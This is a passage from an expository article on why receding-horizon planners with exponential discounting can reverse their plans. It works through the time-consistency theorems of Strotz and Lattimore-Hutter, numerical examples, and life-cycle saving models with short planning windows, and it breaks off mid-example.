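# Preference reversals in receding-horizon and fixed-window planners with exponential discounting

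## Planning over a moving window, and what makes a plan time-consistent

A receding-horizon planner makes a long series of decisions by repeatedly solving a short problem. At each date it finds the best plan over a fixed number of steps, carries out the first step, and then plans again from the next date, with the window moved forward by one step. Engineers call this method model predictive control (MPC) and use it across industry. Chess programs do something similar when they search a fixed number of moves ahead before each move. Cohen and Elliott (2009), in *Time consistency and moving horizons in risk measures*, give an example from bank regulation. Under the Basel II accords, regulators calculate market risk over ten days and credit risk over one year, and those periods roll forward with the calendar.

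A planner with a moving window can abandon its own plans even when nothing unexpected has happened. Each time the window moves, it takes in a date that the last calculation left out, and the best plan with that date included may differ from the best plan without it. This can happen even if the planner discounts future rewards exponentially. Exponential discounting is known as the only kind of discounting that keeps a planner to its plans, but that result assumes that the exponential weights continue forever or end at a fixed date.

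### The planning loop

The planner needs a model, meaning a rule that gives the next state and the reward for each action in each state. It also needs a window length H, the number of dates whose rewards it counts. At date k it goes through four steps:

1. Measure the current state.
2. Use the model to find the sequence of H actions, for dates k to k+H−1, that scores highest on the objective below.
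3. Carry out the first action of that sequence and discard the rest.
4. Move on to date k+1, where the window covers dates k+1 to k+H, and begin again at step 1.

*Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a robotics text, gives essentially this loop. Step 2 produces a fixed list of actions that does not change with what happens along the way. The planner can respond to the world because it measures the state again before every action.

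The objective at date k is a weighted sum of the rewards r_t inside the window:

J_k = r_k + γ·r_(k+1) + γ²·r_(k+2) + … + γ^(H−1)·r_(k+H−1)

The planner's objective at date k is the sum of γ^(t−k)·r_t for t from k to k+H−1. The discount factor γ is below 1, and each further step of delay multiplies a reward's weight by γ. This is exponential discounting, which computer scientists often call "geometric". With H = 5 and γ = 0.95, the planner at date 1 gives the rewards of dates 1 to 5 the weights 1, 0.95, 0.903, 0.857 and 0.815, and gives the reward of date 6 a weight of 0.

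The plan is the whole sequence of actions that the planner chooses at one date. The realised path is the sequence it carries out, made up of the first action of each successive plan. With a window of five dates, the first five actions of the realised path come from five different plans, and those plans need not agree with one another. *Dissipativity and optimal control* (2021), a control theory paper, calls the plans "predictions" and the realised path the "closed-loop solution".

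### Changes of plan that no news explains

*Koopman operator-based model reduction for switched-system control of PDEs* (2017) gives the usual engineering reasons for replanning: the real system differs from its model, and it is subject to disturbances that no sequence of actions fixed in advance could allow for. A drone that a gust has pushed off course should drop its old plan. Revising the plan in this way is not a sign of inconsistency, because the planner has new information.

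The same difficulty arises in economics. Drouhin (2019), in *Non-Stationary Additive Utility and Time Consistency*, observes that in a model with random shocks, a fully rational consumer revises her plan every period, so a changed plan does not by itself show whether she is consistent. He therefore excludes uncertainty, except about the length of life in some examples. An agent is then time-consistent if, without new information, her choice for a future date does not depend on when she makes it.

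Suppose likewise that the receding-horizon planner has a correct model covering every date, including those beyond the window, and that there is no noise. Every measurement in step 1 then returns the state that the planner predicted. If the realised path still departs from an earlier plan, and the planner was not merely breaking a tie, only the movement of the window can explain the departure.

Under these assumptions, the planner has the same information about date 6 at date 1 and date 2, and only its objective changes. It could have looked up the reward of date 6 in its model at date 1, but its objective then gave that reward a weight of zero. If the planner could not have known about date 6 until date 2, the revision would be a response to news, as in the example of the gust of wind. Real applications often mix the two, but the argument is much easier to follow with the news removed.

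A reversal is a change of choice between the same options, with no new information, caused only by the passing of time. A planner is time-consistent if it never reverses in this way, so when a date comes, it still chooses what it planned for that date. *General Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2013) makes this precise. It defines a policy as a rule that gives an action for every possible history, and it lets the planner use a different set of weights at each date. The weights are time-consistent if, in every environment, the policies that are best by the weights of one date are also the best by the weights of any other.

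This definition compares whole sets of best policies, so a planner that switches between two equally good plans does not count as inconsistent. It also covers every environment, so a weighting is not time-consistent if it produces a reversal in even one. A planner with such a weighting may rarely or never encounter an environment where a reversal occurs.

### Strotz and the constant rate

The classic result comes from Strotz (1955), *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*. A consumer has a fixed stock to use up by an end date T. At date τ, the consumer chooses the consumption path that maximises a weighted total of momentary utilities, where the weight on date t is λ(t−τ), a function of the delay. The best plan makes the discounted marginal utility (the weighted value of one more unit) the same at all dates. If the consumer reconsiders at a later date, delays are measured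 from that date, and the best plan for the remaining stock will generally differ from the original, even if everything has happened as expected.

A plan stays the same when it is reconsidered at any later date only if the discount weight λ falls at a constant proportional rate, that is, if λ(t) = k^t for some constant k. Strotz called this the "harmony case" and explained it using the years 1956, 1957 and 1958. Under a constant rate, the importance of 1957 relative to 1958 is the same whether judged in 1956 or 1957. Someone who decides in 1956 how to divide consumption between the two later years will therefore choose the same division when deciding again in 1957.

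The result covers only weights that depend on delay alone, though people tend to omit this restriction when they repeat the result. Strotz distinguished delay from calendar date. He might give extra weight to drinking champagne on 26 September because the day is near or because it is his birthday, and only the nearness changes as the day approaches. Weights attached to calendar dates can take almost any shape without causing reversals. Hutter (2006), in *General Discounting versus Average Reward*, gives date t the weight 1/t², counted from the start of the agent's life. The resulting agent grows more farsighted with age but never goes back on a plan. Drouhin's consumer, who values consumption more in summer than in winter, is equally consistent. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) describes exponential discounting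 as the only temporally consistent form, which is true for functions of delay but not for every kind of discounting.

Strotz's end date T is a calendar date that stays the same whenever the consumer reconsiders. A receding-horizon planner's last date is k+H−1, which moves with k. In Strotz's terms, this moving cut-off is part of the discount function λ, which equals γ^n for delays n from 0 to H−1 and zero for every longer delay. Because this function is not a constant raised to the power of the delay, the harmony case does not cover it.

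### The general condition

Lattimore and Hutter's Theorem 13 deals with calendar weights, delay weights and cut-offs together. Write d(k,t) for the weight that the planner at date k puts on a reward at date t. The weights are time-consistent if and only if, for each date k, there is a single positive number α_k such that

d(k,t) = α_k · d(1,t) for every date t from k onwards.

In words, the weights at date k must be proportional to the weights at date 1 on every date still to come.

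Proportional weights are sufficient for time consistency because multiplying all the weights by the same positive number multiplies every plan's score by that number, which leaves the ranking of the plans unchanged. The weights on past dates are irrelevant because no remaining choice affects those dates.

For the other direction Lattimore and Hutter use a very small environment, in which the planner can have a reward r₁ at date t₁ or a reward r₂ at date t₂, and nothing else. Choose the two rewards so that the planner at date 1 is exactly indifferent:

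r₁·d(1,t₁) = r₂·d(1,t₂)

A consistent planner must still be indifferent at date k, so the two weights must have the same ratio at date k as at date 1. Applying the same argument to t₂ and t₃, then to t₃ and t₄, and so on, shows that the weights on all remaining dates differ between date 1 and date k only by a common factor α_k. If some ratio had changed, a slight adjustment to one reward would make the planner prefer one option at date 1 and the other at date k.

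The condition also covers weights of zero, the case that matters for a window. Suppose the planner gives a later date zero weight at date 1 and positive weight at date k. At date 1, it would give up any reward on the later date, however large, for any reward, however small, on a date with positive weight. At date k, it would refuse that trade if the reward on the later date were large enough.

Strotz's result follows directly. If the weights depend only on delay, with f(n) the weight at delay n, then proportionality between date 1 and date 2 requires f(n) = α₂·f(n+1) for every n, so each weight is the same fraction of the one before it. This is exponential discounting, with γ = 1/α₂.

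With γ = 0.95, we can apply the condition to a sum that never ends, one that ends at a fixed deadline (date 5), and one that ends at the edge of a moving window (H = 5). The table gives the weights as seen from date 1 and then from date 2.

| Weights | Standpoint | Date 2 | Date 3 | Date 4 | Date 5 | Date 6 | Date 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential, no end | Date 1 | 0.950 | 0.903 | 0.857 | 0.815 | 0.774 | 0.735 |
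| | Date 2 | 1.000 | 0.950 | 0.903 | 0.857 | 0.815 | 0.774 |
| Exponential, fixed deadline | Date 1 | 0.950 | 0.903 | 0.857 | 0.815 | 0 | 0 |
| | Date 2 | 1.000 | 0.950 | 0.903 | 0.857 | 0 | 0 |
| Exponential, moving window | Date 1 | 0.950 | 0.903 | 0.857 | 0.815 | 0 | 0 |
| | Date 2 | 1.000 | 0.950 | 0.903 | 0.857 | 0.815 | 0 |

Without an end date, every weight grows by the factor α₂ = 1/0.95, about 1.053, between date 1 and date 2, so the condition holds. The planner is still fairly short-sighted. Hutter measures this by an effective horizon, the delay beyond which half of the total weight remains, which is about 13.5 steps for γ = 0.95. This horizon moves forward with the planner as a window does, yet it causes no reversals, because the weights beyond it are small but never zero.

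The fixed deadline also passes the consistency test. The weights on dates 2 to 5 grow by the same factor of 1.053, and the weights on dates 6 and 7 stay at zero, which is 1.053 times zero. Lattimore and Hutter call the undiscounted version of this case "fixed lifetime" and find it consistent, but they object on practical grounds that somebody has to know the lifetime in advance.

The moving window fails only because of the weight on date 6. From date 1 to date 2, the weights on dates 2 to 5 grow by a factor of 1.053 as before, but the weight on date 6 goes from 0 to 0.815, and no factor turns zero into a positive number. At date 1 this planner has the same weights as the planner with the deadline and would choose the same plan. Their weights differ at date 2, when the planner with the deadline has four dates left to count and the moving-window planner has five again.

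None of this depends on the size of γ. Lattimore and Hutter's example of a moving window, which they call a "constant horizon", has no discounting inside it and fails in the same way. In one environment, the resulting agent puts off collecting a reward forever. In an earlier version of their work, *Time Consistent Discounting*, Lattimore and Hutter (2011) say that cutting off consistent weights at a fixed depth makes an agent "potentially" time-inconsistent. They need the qualifier because the theorem guarantees a reversal only in some environment, not in every one.

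The discounting is exponential only inside the window, where each step of delay from 0 to H−1 reduces a reward's weight by the same 5 per cent. Two rewards that both lie inside the window keep their ranking until the earlier one falls due. The full sequence of weights is 1, 0.95, 0.903, 0.857, 0.815, 0, 0 and so on. The weight falls by 100 per cent between the fifth and sixth terms, so "exponential discounter" describes only the first five terms of the sequence.

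A theorem by Halevy, which Drouhin reports, leads to the same conclusion. For preferences over time, any two of time invariance, stationarity and time consistency imply the third. Time invariance means that the planner applies the same rule at every date, shifted to start from that date. Stationarity means that, viewed from a single date, postponing two rewards by an equal amount never changes their ranking. A receding-horizon planner is time-invariant by construction. It is not stationary, because if two rewards are postponed together far enough, the later one drops out of the window while the earlier one is still inside. It therefore cannot be time-consistent.

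### Two readings of the window

So far we have treated the window as a set of weights, and the reason for it has not mattered. A planner might have a window for two quite different reasons.

The window may express what the planner cares about. Lattimore and Hutter describe their constant-horizon agent as one that "only cares about the future up to H time-steps away". Rewards beyond the window are worth nothing to it, so the reward at date 6 has no value at date 1 but gains value at date 2, when the window reaches it. On this reading, the planner makes no mistake at any date, because it always does what is best by its current objective, but that objective changes as the window moves. Strotz described a person in a comparable position as "an infinity of individuals", one for each moment, with the familiar problem of whose wishes ought to count.

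Alternatively, the planner or its designer may care about the later rewards, but the planner cannot compute that far ahead. This is the usual interpretation in engineering. *Empowering Optimal Control with Machine Learning* (2022) presents MPC as a way of approximately solving one long problem through a series of much easier short ones. Hutter mentions chess, where a fixed search depth keeps the tree of possible moves reasonably small. Cohen and Elliott give a related motive, the difficulty of forecasting. Over very long periods, an investor can hardly predict even the distribution of outcomes, and may prefer to look one year ahead, every year.

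*Dissipativity and optimal control* helps clarify the computational reading. If the planner could solve the problem with no end date, it could run the same loop, taking the first action and solving again, and its behaviour would be optimal. The error comes from replacing the endless problem with a finite one, not from replanning itself.

The two readings produce the same weights and actions, so an observer could not tell them apart from the planner's choices in the loop. They differ in how to judge a reversal. If the window approximates a longer sum, reversals should be judged by that longer sum, and a change of plan at date 2 may well be an improvement, since the new plan takes account of a date that always mattered. Cohen and Elliott call a decision "dependable" in the favourable case, where the planner would have ranked the revised plan at least as high as the original if it had been able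 to consider the later revision from the start.

If the window expresses what the planner cares about, there is no single standard for judging its plans, because the planner ranks the possible paths differently at date 1 and date 2. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* notes that, for inconsistent agents in general, there is no longer one unambiguous sense in which one policy is better than another. Measuring the loss from a reversal therefore requires specifying the date whose preferences are used.

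## How the moving edge of the window changes a plan

A moving window can cause a reversal even when there are only two rewards to choose between. Suppose a planner can have either 10 units at date 6 or 15 units at date 9. It has a window of five dates (H = 5) and a discount factor of 0.95, and its model contains both amounts and both dates from the start.

### Two rewards, date by date

A reward's score is its size times the weight of its date, which is zero outside the window.

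| Date | Window | Score of 10 units at date 6 | Score of 15 units at date 9 | Preferred reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 to 5 | 0 | 0 | neither |
| 2 | 2 to 6 | 8.1 | 0 | 10 units |
| 3 | 3 to 7 | 8.6 | 0 | 10 units |
| 4 | 4 to 8 | 9.0 | 0 | 10 units |
| 5 | 5 to 9 | 9.5 | 12.2 | 15 units |
| 6 | 6 to 10 | 10.0 | 12.9 | 15 units |

At date 1 neither reward lies in the window, so the planner is indifferent. From date 2 to date 4 the window includes only the 10 units, and the planner plans to take them. At date 5 the window reaches date 9 and includes the 15 units, which are worth 15 × 0.95⁴ = 12.2, compared with 10 × 0.95 = 9.5 for the 10 units. The planner switches to the 15 units, although it has received no new information since date 4.

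At date 1, a planner with the same γ and no window values the 10 units at 7.7 and the 15 units at 10.0. It prefers the 15 units then and at every later date, so the discount factor did not make the 10 units attractive.

The same steps work for any two positive rewards, a at date s and b at a later date t, with a gap of g = t − s between them:

- Up to date s−H the planner counts neither reward and is indifferent.
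- From date s−H+1 to date t−H it counts only a, and prefers a.
- From date t−H+1 to date s it counts both, and prefers b if b·γ^g is greater than a.

Once both rewards are in the window, their ranking stays put. That leaves one date at which the planner can drop a reward it preferred, date t−H+1, when the later reward enters the window. The switch can only go from the sooner reward to the later one, and since γ^g is below 1, the later one has to be larger. A switch in the other direction would require the later reward to lose weight relative to the sooner one. Its relative weight starts at zero and rises to γ^g, and it never falls while both rewards are still ahead. (The move from indifference to a preference at date 2 already breaches Lattimore and Hutter's definition, because the set of best policies shrinks, but the planner gives up nothing that it preferred.)

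If the gap between the rewards is H or more, the planner never counts both while the sooner one is still available. With a window of three dates, the planner at date 6 looks only as far as date 8, so it takes the 10 units without considering the 15. With a window of nine dates or more, it counts both rewards from date 1 and prefers the 15 units throughout. Only windows of four to eight dates produce a reversal between these two rewards. A planner that never reverses its preference may therefore have a window long enough to choose the better reward, or one too short to compare the two.

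With costs, the preference switches in the opposite direction. Suppose the planner must pay either 10 units at date 6 or 15 units at date 9. At dates 2 to 4, it prefers the later payment because it ignores costs outside the window. At date 5, the window includes both payments, and the planner decides to pay early because the discounted cost is 9.5, compared with 12.2 for paying later.

### When the choice becomes binding

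Whether the planner gets 10 units or 15 depends on when it has to commit. Suppose the rewards lie at the ends of two roads. If the roads split at date 3, the planner takes the one to the 10 units. At date 5 it would prefer the other road but can no longer reach it. If the roads split at date 5 or 6, the planner abandons the plan it held at dates 2 to 4 and takes the road to the 15 units.

When the roads part early, the planner sets out for the 10 units and collects them, so an observer who sees only its movements would notice nothing odd. Yet this case has the worse result, judged by exponential discounting without a window, so visible changes of plan are a poor measure of how much harm a window does. Holding this planner to its early plan would make the result worse, whereas hyperbolic discounters are usually advised to commit early.

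Each pair of rewards allows only one reversal, but the overall plan can change more often. If a third option offers 20 units at date 12 and the planner can still have only one of the three, its plan changes twice. It switches from the 10 units to the 15 at date 5, and from the 15 to the 20 at date 8, when the 15 units score 14.3 and the 20 score 16.3.

### What every revision has in common

A similar direction rule holds well beyond choices between single rewards. When a planner moves from date k to date k+1 in a world without noise, its old and new windows share the dates k+1 to k+H−1, and the new window adds date k+H. Let A be the total of the rewards on the shared dates, discounted to date k+1, and let R be the reward on date k+H, which has weight w = γ^(H−1).

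What remains of the old plan is the best way of maximising A alone, given the state that the planner has reached. The new plan maximises A + w·R. If R(old) is the most that the planner could get on the entering date after following the old plan to its end, then

A(old) ≥ A(new), and

A(new) + w·R(new) ≥ A(old) + w·R(old).

Both can hold only if R(new) is at least as large as R(old), and R(new) is strictly larger when the planner strictly prefers the new plan. Every revision that does more than break a tie therefore increases the reward on the entering date without increasing the combined reward on the shared dates.

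The proof assumes that the planner faces the same options at both dates, and it covers only one new date. A revision may raise the reward on date k+H but sharply lower it on date k+H+1, which still has zero weight, so the rule does not guarantee that replanning helps in the long run.

### Using up a stock

When the planner can divide a stock as it likes, the reversals occur at every step and are a matter of degree. Suppose the planner has 100 units to consume over time, consuming c units at a date yields a reward of ln c, and the stock earns no interest. H is again 5 and γ is 0.95.

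As in Strotz's problem, the best plan equalises the discounted marginal reward, here γ^n/c, so planned consumption falls by 5 per cent at each step. The amounts have to add up to the stock x, so the planner consumes x/S now and plans to consume γ·x/S next, γ²·x/S after that, and so on, where

S = 1 + γ + γ² + γ³ + γ⁴ = (1 − γ^5)/(1 − γ) = 4.52.

The planner consumes a share of 1/4.52, or 22.1 per cent, at each date. Its plan leaves nothing at the end of the window because a leftover unit would add nothing to the score. Running out at date 6 would be disastrous under logarithmic utility, since ln c falls without limit as c approaches zero, but at date 1 the planner gives date 6 no weight.

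At date 2 the planner has 77.9 units left. The old plan was to consume 21.0 of them and spread the rest over the next three dates. The new window again contains five dates, so the planner again consumes 22.1 per cent of its stock, which is now 17.2 units. The table continues this path to date 6 and adds the path of a planner with the same γ and no window, which consumes 5 per cent of its stock at each date.

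| Date | Plan made at date 1 | Realised path | Same γ, no window |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22.1 | 22.1 | 5.0 |
| 2 | 21.0 | 17.2 | 4.8 |
| 3 | 19.9 | 13.4 | 4.5 |
| 4 | 19.0 | 10.4 | 4.3 |
| 5 | 18.0 | 8.1 | 4.1 |
| Stock left after date 5 | 0 | 28.7 | 77.4 |
| 6 | 0 | 6.3 | 3.9 |

In this example, every revision makes the planner save more than it had planned. Let S_H be the sum S with H terms, so that S_H = 1 + γ·S_(H−1). After consuming x/S_H, the planner has x·γ·S_(H−1)/S_H left. It had planned to consume γ·x/S_H at the next date, which is 1/S_(H−1) of what is left. When that date arrives, it consumes only 1/S_H of what is left, which is a smaller share because S_H is always larger than S_(H−1). Here S_4 is 3.71 and S_5 is 4.52, so at each date the planner consumes 18 per cent less than it planned one step earlier.

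Logarithmic utility makes the sums easy, but the result also holds for any reward function in which each extra unit adds less than the last. When the window moves, the same remaining stock has to cover one more date, while the relative weights of the other dates don't change. If the new date receives anything, every other date receives less.

The planner repeatedly consumes less than it had planned, but at first it still consumes more than a planner without a window. It consumes 22.1 units at date 1, compared with 5 for the planner without a window. Its consumption remains higher through date 8 and stays lower from date 9 on. Nearly all of the early overconsumption comes from the window rather than from discounting inside it, since the planner would still consume 20 units at date 1 with no discounting at all (γ = 1). A longer window reduces both the overconsumption and the revisions. With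 H = 20, the first step uses 7.8 per cent of the stock, and each revision cuts consumption by about 3 per cent.

The realised path shrinks by a constant factor, 1 − 1/S = 0.779, at each step. A planner with no window and a discount factor of 0.779 would consume exactly the same amounts and would never change a plan. Feigenbaum (2015), in *Equivalent Representations of Non-Exponential Discounting Models*, proves a continuous-time version for a household with a finite life. With logarithmic utility, a household that discounts at rate ρ and values only the next H years behaves, until the end of its life comes into view, like a consistent exponential discounter with the higher rate

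ρ / (1 − e^(−ρH)).

Researchers cannot distinguish the two from records of what a household consumed. They would have to ask the household, at several ages, what it planned to consume later.

Feigenbaum concludes that this kind of inconsistency is at worst a "benign form of bounded rationality", since a consistent planner would do the same. He accepts that the equivalence fails when people choose between options that differ only in the future, as in the two-reward example, but thinks such choices are rare outside experiments. He seems to dismiss them too quickly for the case of a planner that has to commit resources early. The equivalence is also no reason to judge the planner by the higher discount rate. If its designer used the window to approximate a longer sum, consuming 22 per cent at each date is a mistake, even though a consistent planner with the higher rate would do the same.

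### A working life seen through a sliding window

The best-known application of this mechanism is to household saving. In *Short-term planning and the life-cycle consumption puzzle*, Caliendo and Aadland (2004) wanted to explain why household consumption rises with age, peaks at around 45 to 50 and then falls. The standard life-cycle model, in which a person plans consumption up to the date of death, does not produce this hump. In that model, consumption grows smoothly throughout life if the interest rate exceeds the person's discount rate, and declines smoothly if the discount rate is higher.

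Their consumer starts work at 25 with no savings, earns a constant wage of $40,000 a year and retires at 65. The interest rate is 6 per cent and the discount rate is 3 per cent. The parameter φ, set at 1.5, determines how strongly the consumer prefers even consumption over time. The model has no uncertainty and no limit on borrowing within the window, so only the window can produce a hump in consumption.

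Time is continuous, so the consumer replans at every instant. Each plan covers the next x years and leaves no savings at the end. Savings never run out during working life because that end date keeps moving later. Caliendo and Aadland describe realised consumption as the envelope of the initial values of infinitely many plans, meaning that it consists of the first point of each plan.

The model has an exact solution with two phases. While retirement lies beyond the x-year window, the consumer spreads savings and x years of wages over x years of consumption. Once retirement is inside the window, fewer than x years of wages must cover x years of consumption, and the shortfall grows as retirement approaches. Consumption therefore peaks exactly x years before retirement.

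| Window | Age at peak | Peak consumption relative to consumption at 25 | Wealth at retirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 55 | 1.16 | $190,000 |
| 15 years | 50 | 1.22 | $315,000 |
| 20 years | 45 | 1.23 | $445,000 |

In the ten-year case, calculated with their parameters, the consumer spends about $36,500 a year at 25 and plans for consumption to grow by 2 per cent a year. It grows by only 1.2 per cent, because each new date that enters the window adds a wage of $40,000 and planned consumption of about $44,600, and the consumer has to cover the difference by spending less at earlier dates. So even in the rising half of the hump, the consumer revises the plan towards more saving, as in the stock example. By 55 the consumer has saved about $48,000, a quarter of the eventual retirement wealth. The rest comes from the last ten years of work, when consumption falls from about $42,300 to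 $22,900 a year.

Caliendo and Aadland compare their peak ratios of 1.16 to 1.23 with two published estimates from household data, 1.1 by Gourinchas and Parker and 1.34 by Fernández-Villaverde and Krueger. The model's ratios fall between these estimates, but the range is wide enough that this is a weak test. The age of the peak is a stricter test, and a window of 15 to 20 years matches it better than a window of ten. The model also produces a sharp corner at the peak where the data have a smooth curve, but averaging over consumers with different windows rounds it off.

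These figures come from the March 2004 working paper. The article appeared under the same title in the *Journal of Economic Dynamics and Control* (Caliendo and Aadland 2007).

### Income beyond the edge

A 25-year-old with a ten-year window ignores both consumption and wages after the age of 35, and will not borrow against those wages. Cottle Hunt and Findley (2020), in *Short Planning Horizons and the Save More Tomorrow Program*, defend the rule that planned savings reach zero at the end of the window. They argue that anyone who meant to hold assets beyond that point would have to be planning for later consumption or a bequest, and so would not really be shortsighted. Later models keep the rule, including the one in *To Plan, or Not to Plan?* (Cottle Hunt, Neumuller and Shivdasani, 2022), where households choose the length of their own window.

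The planner ignores income that falls beyond the window. Unlike in the stock example, a new date entering the window can therefore add income as well as consumption to be funded, and the income may be larger. Park (2012), in *Intertemporal Choices with Temporal Preferences*, works through a life of four 15-year periods, with incomes of 1, 3, 2 and 0 and a window of two periods. The annual interest rate is 3.5 per cent, and the consumer's discount rate exactly offsets it, so every plan has level consumption.

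In the first period the consumer counts incomes of 1 and 3 and plans to consume 1.75 in both periods. In the second period the income of 2 comes into view. Because it is more than 1.75, the consumer raises consumption to 1.84. Then the final income of 0 comes into view, and consumption drops to 1.15 for the rest of life. A consumer who counted all four periods from the start would consume about 1.62 in each.

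Park proves that a hump arises for any discount factor if the last income is zero and the income that enters the window in the second period is high enough. When discounting and interest cancel out, that income is high enough if it exceeds the consumption already planned. Careers in which pay rises until retirement easily meet this condition.

The direction rule does not apply to the upward revision, even though the consumer gains on a date that the old plan already covered, because the options have changed along with the weights. In the first period the consumer could not plan to spend any of the third period's income. Park describes the consumer as learning about future income as time passes, which makes the upward revision closer to the case of the drone and the gust of wind than to a pure reversal. Models of this family mix the two cases, so their reversals are less clear evidence about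 discounting than those in the two-reward example.

Feigenbaum models a household that values consumption only inside the window but knows its lifetime income and can borrow against it. He assumes logarithmic utility, an interest rate of 3.4 per cent, a 19-year window with no discounting inside it, and death at 80. The effective discount rate is then 1/19, or 5.2 per cent. Because this is above the interest rate, consumption falls steeply until age 61 and then rises, whereas in the data it rises and then falls. The pattern does not come from his choice of numbers. With Caliendo and Aadland's 6 per cent interest, 3 per cent discounting and ten-year window, Feigenbaum's formula gives an effective discount rate of 11.6 per cent, and consumption again falls until the end of life enters the window.

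The hump therefore depends on whether the household counts income beyond the edge of the window, and applying the window only to its preferences does not produce one. A household that cannot plan past the edge leaves later income out of its plan, while one that merely does not care about later consumption spends that income early.

Savings that the consumer cannot touch until after the edge are one kind of resource that the plan does not count. Cottle Hunt and Findley use this to study Save More Tomorrow, a programme in which employees agree in advance to put part of their future pay rises into a retirement account. A well-informed consumer with full access to credit could undo such a scheme by saving less elsewhere or borrowing more. A consumer with a five-year window undoes little or none of it before the age of 60, because the locked account has no value inside the window until then. In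 their model, the scheme is worth 13 per cent of lifetime consumption to someone with that window and no state pension. That figure comes from a simulation that assumes the consumer stays enrolled, not from measurements of actual savers.

### Fitting the window to data

Caliendo and Aadland chose their interest rate freely, which makes it fairly easy for a model to match a consumption profile. Park removes that freedom by placing the consumers in an economy with overlapping generations and firms that use labour and capital. Households' saving supplies the capital, so the interest rate must make the amount they save equal the capital firms use.

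The hump in consumption remains for windows of 5 to 26 years. To find the best window, Park compares the model with the consumption profile that Gourinchas and Parker estimated for the United States. A window of 18 years gives the smallest overall deviation, 20 years best matches the age of the peak, and 22 years best matches the ratio of peak to initial consumption. Households' risk aversion hardly affects the ranking. But unless risk aversion is low, very short windows require a discount factor above 1, meaning that people value next year's consumption more than this year's.

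Park and Feigenbaum (2018), in *Bounded rationality, lifecycle consumption, and Social Security*, find that a 20-year window fits best in a model of the same kind. The age at which consumption peaks is robust to adding mortality risk, the US public pension system and quasi-hyperbolic discounting. With a short window, they can explain both the timing of the hump and why a pension system of the present size might be optimal. Quasi-hyperbolic discounting in place of the window explains the pension system but not the timing, and adding it to the window changes almost nothing. In *Bounded Rationality and Optimal Retirement Age*, Park lets the household choose when to retire, and the intended retirement date then shifts as the window moves.

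All these tests compare the model with average consumption at each age. Showing a reversal would require comparing a household's plan with what the same household later did, which none of them does. Uncertain income, changing family size and limits on borrowing can also produce a hump, and Caliendo and Aadland present the window as an addition to these explanations.

More direct evidence comes from the Health and Retirement Study, a survey of older Americans that asked which period mattered most in planning the family's saving and spending. Cottle Hunt and Findley report that in the 1992 wave, 61 per cent of respondents aged fifty and over chose the next few years or something shorter, 30 per cent the next five to ten years, and 9 per cent more than ten years. Caliendo and Aadland take similar figures from Lusardi's work with the same survey: about 9 per cent of households had a horizon of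 about a year, 35 per cent a few years, 32 per cent five to ten years, and 8 per cent longer. About a third of people aged 51 to 61 had not begun to think about retirement.

Without discounting, a planner with a moving window of H dates consumes 1/H of whatever it has at each date. Milton Friedman held that people spend about a third of a temporary gain in income within the year, which implies a horizon of three years.

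These findings make short horizons plausible, but they give the model only limited support. Respondents named the period "most important" to them, and someone who finds the next few years most important can still give some weight to retirement. A respondent who discounts smoothly and never reverses a plan could therefore give the same answer as one with a sharp cut-off. Park and Feigenbaum regard their 20-year window as well supported by surveys of retirement planning, yet fewer than one in ten respondents in the Health and Retirement Study named a period longer than ten years. The respondents' age may explain part of this gap, since people past fifty have fewer years left to plan for.

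Other research suggests that a planning horizon is distinct from impatience. Caliendo and Aadland cite Ameriks, Caplin and Leahy, who found that a household's propensity to plan was unrelated to its discount factor, and Lusardi, who found that planning predicted wealth even after she controlled for time preference. These findings fit a model in which H and γ are separate quantities, but they don't show whether the weights fall to zero at the edge or only become small.

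## Plans that are postponed for ever

In the two-reward example, the planner changes its plan but still collects a reward. Lattimore and Hutter describe an agent that plans at every date to collect a reward at the next date, and so never collects one.

### A reward that grows with waiting

The agent has a window of two dates (H = 2) and does not discount inside it. At each date n it can wait, which gives no reward, or collect a reward of n/(n+1). It can collect only once. The reward is 1/2 at date 1, 2/3 at date 2, 3/4 at date 3, and so on towards 1.

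At date 1 the agent can collect 1/2 now or 2/3 at date 2, so it plans to wait one step and then collect. At date 2 its window also includes date 3, where the reward is 3/4, so it waits another step. Since (n+1)/(n+2) is always larger than n/(n+1), the agent postpones collecting at every date. The score of its current plan keeps rising, from 2/3 to 3/4 to 4/5, while its total reward stays at zero.

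Each revision follows the direction rule, because the agent gives up a reward on a shared date for a larger one on the entering date. But by the time the entering date arrives, the agent has given up that larger reward too.

A longer window makes no difference. If the window covers H dates, the agent plans to collect on the last of them, which is always H−1 steps away. The agent collects only if the window covers a single date, because it then has no later date to consider and takes 1/2 at date 1.

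Hutter had already used almost the same example in 2006, with a reward of (k−1)/k at step k, to show that agents with a moving window can "change their mind". He also used it to show a problem with agents that have no window and no discounting. An agent that maximises its total reward up to a fixed date m collects at date m. As m grows without limit, the agent collects later and later, and in the limit it never collects, although it could get a reward as close to 1 as it liked. Without discounting, every later date gives a larger reward, so there is no best date to collect, and the window is not the only cause of the agent's failure.

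Discounting provides a best date. At date n, an agent with H = 2 and discount factor γ waits only if

γ·(n+1)/(n+2) > n/(n+1).

Since n(n+2) equals (n+1)² − 1, this simplifies to (n+1)²·(1−γ) < 1, or

n + 1 < 1/√(1−γ).

With γ = 0.95 the right-hand side is 4.47, so the agent waits at dates 1, 2 and 3 and collects at date 4.

| Date | Collect now | Collect at the next date, no discounting | Collect at the next date, γ = 0.95 |
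|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.667 | 0.633 |
| 2 | 0.667 | 0.750 | 0.713 |
| 3 | 0.750 | 0.800 | 0.760 |
| 4 | 0.800 | 0.833 | 0.792 |
| 5 | 0.833 | 0.857 | 0.814 |

A planner with the same γ and no window also collects at date 4, where γ^n·n/(n+1) is largest. Lattimore and Hutter make the same comparison in general terms and find that an agent with exponential discounting and no window always collects at some finite date. A more patient agent waits longer, until date 31 if γ is 0.999.

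Discounting prevents endless postponement here because there is only one reward to collect. Let b_n be the reward for collecting at date n, and suppose that γ^n·b_n is largest at some date. A planner that reaches this date finds nothing better in its window, however long the window is, so it collects. It can collect too early if a better date lies beyond its window, but never too late. This argument fails when a decision leads to a stream of gains and losses, because the window then cuts off the stream and the planner can choose where the cut falls.

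### Waiting to enter a cycle

Suppose a planner can either wait, which pays 0, or enter an endless cycle that pays −1, +3, −1, +3 and so on. Once it has entered, it cannot leave the cycle or pause it. The discount factor is 0.9. Over an infinite horizon, entering at once is worth

(−1 + 0.9·3)/(1 − 0.9²) = 1.7/0.19 = 8.95.

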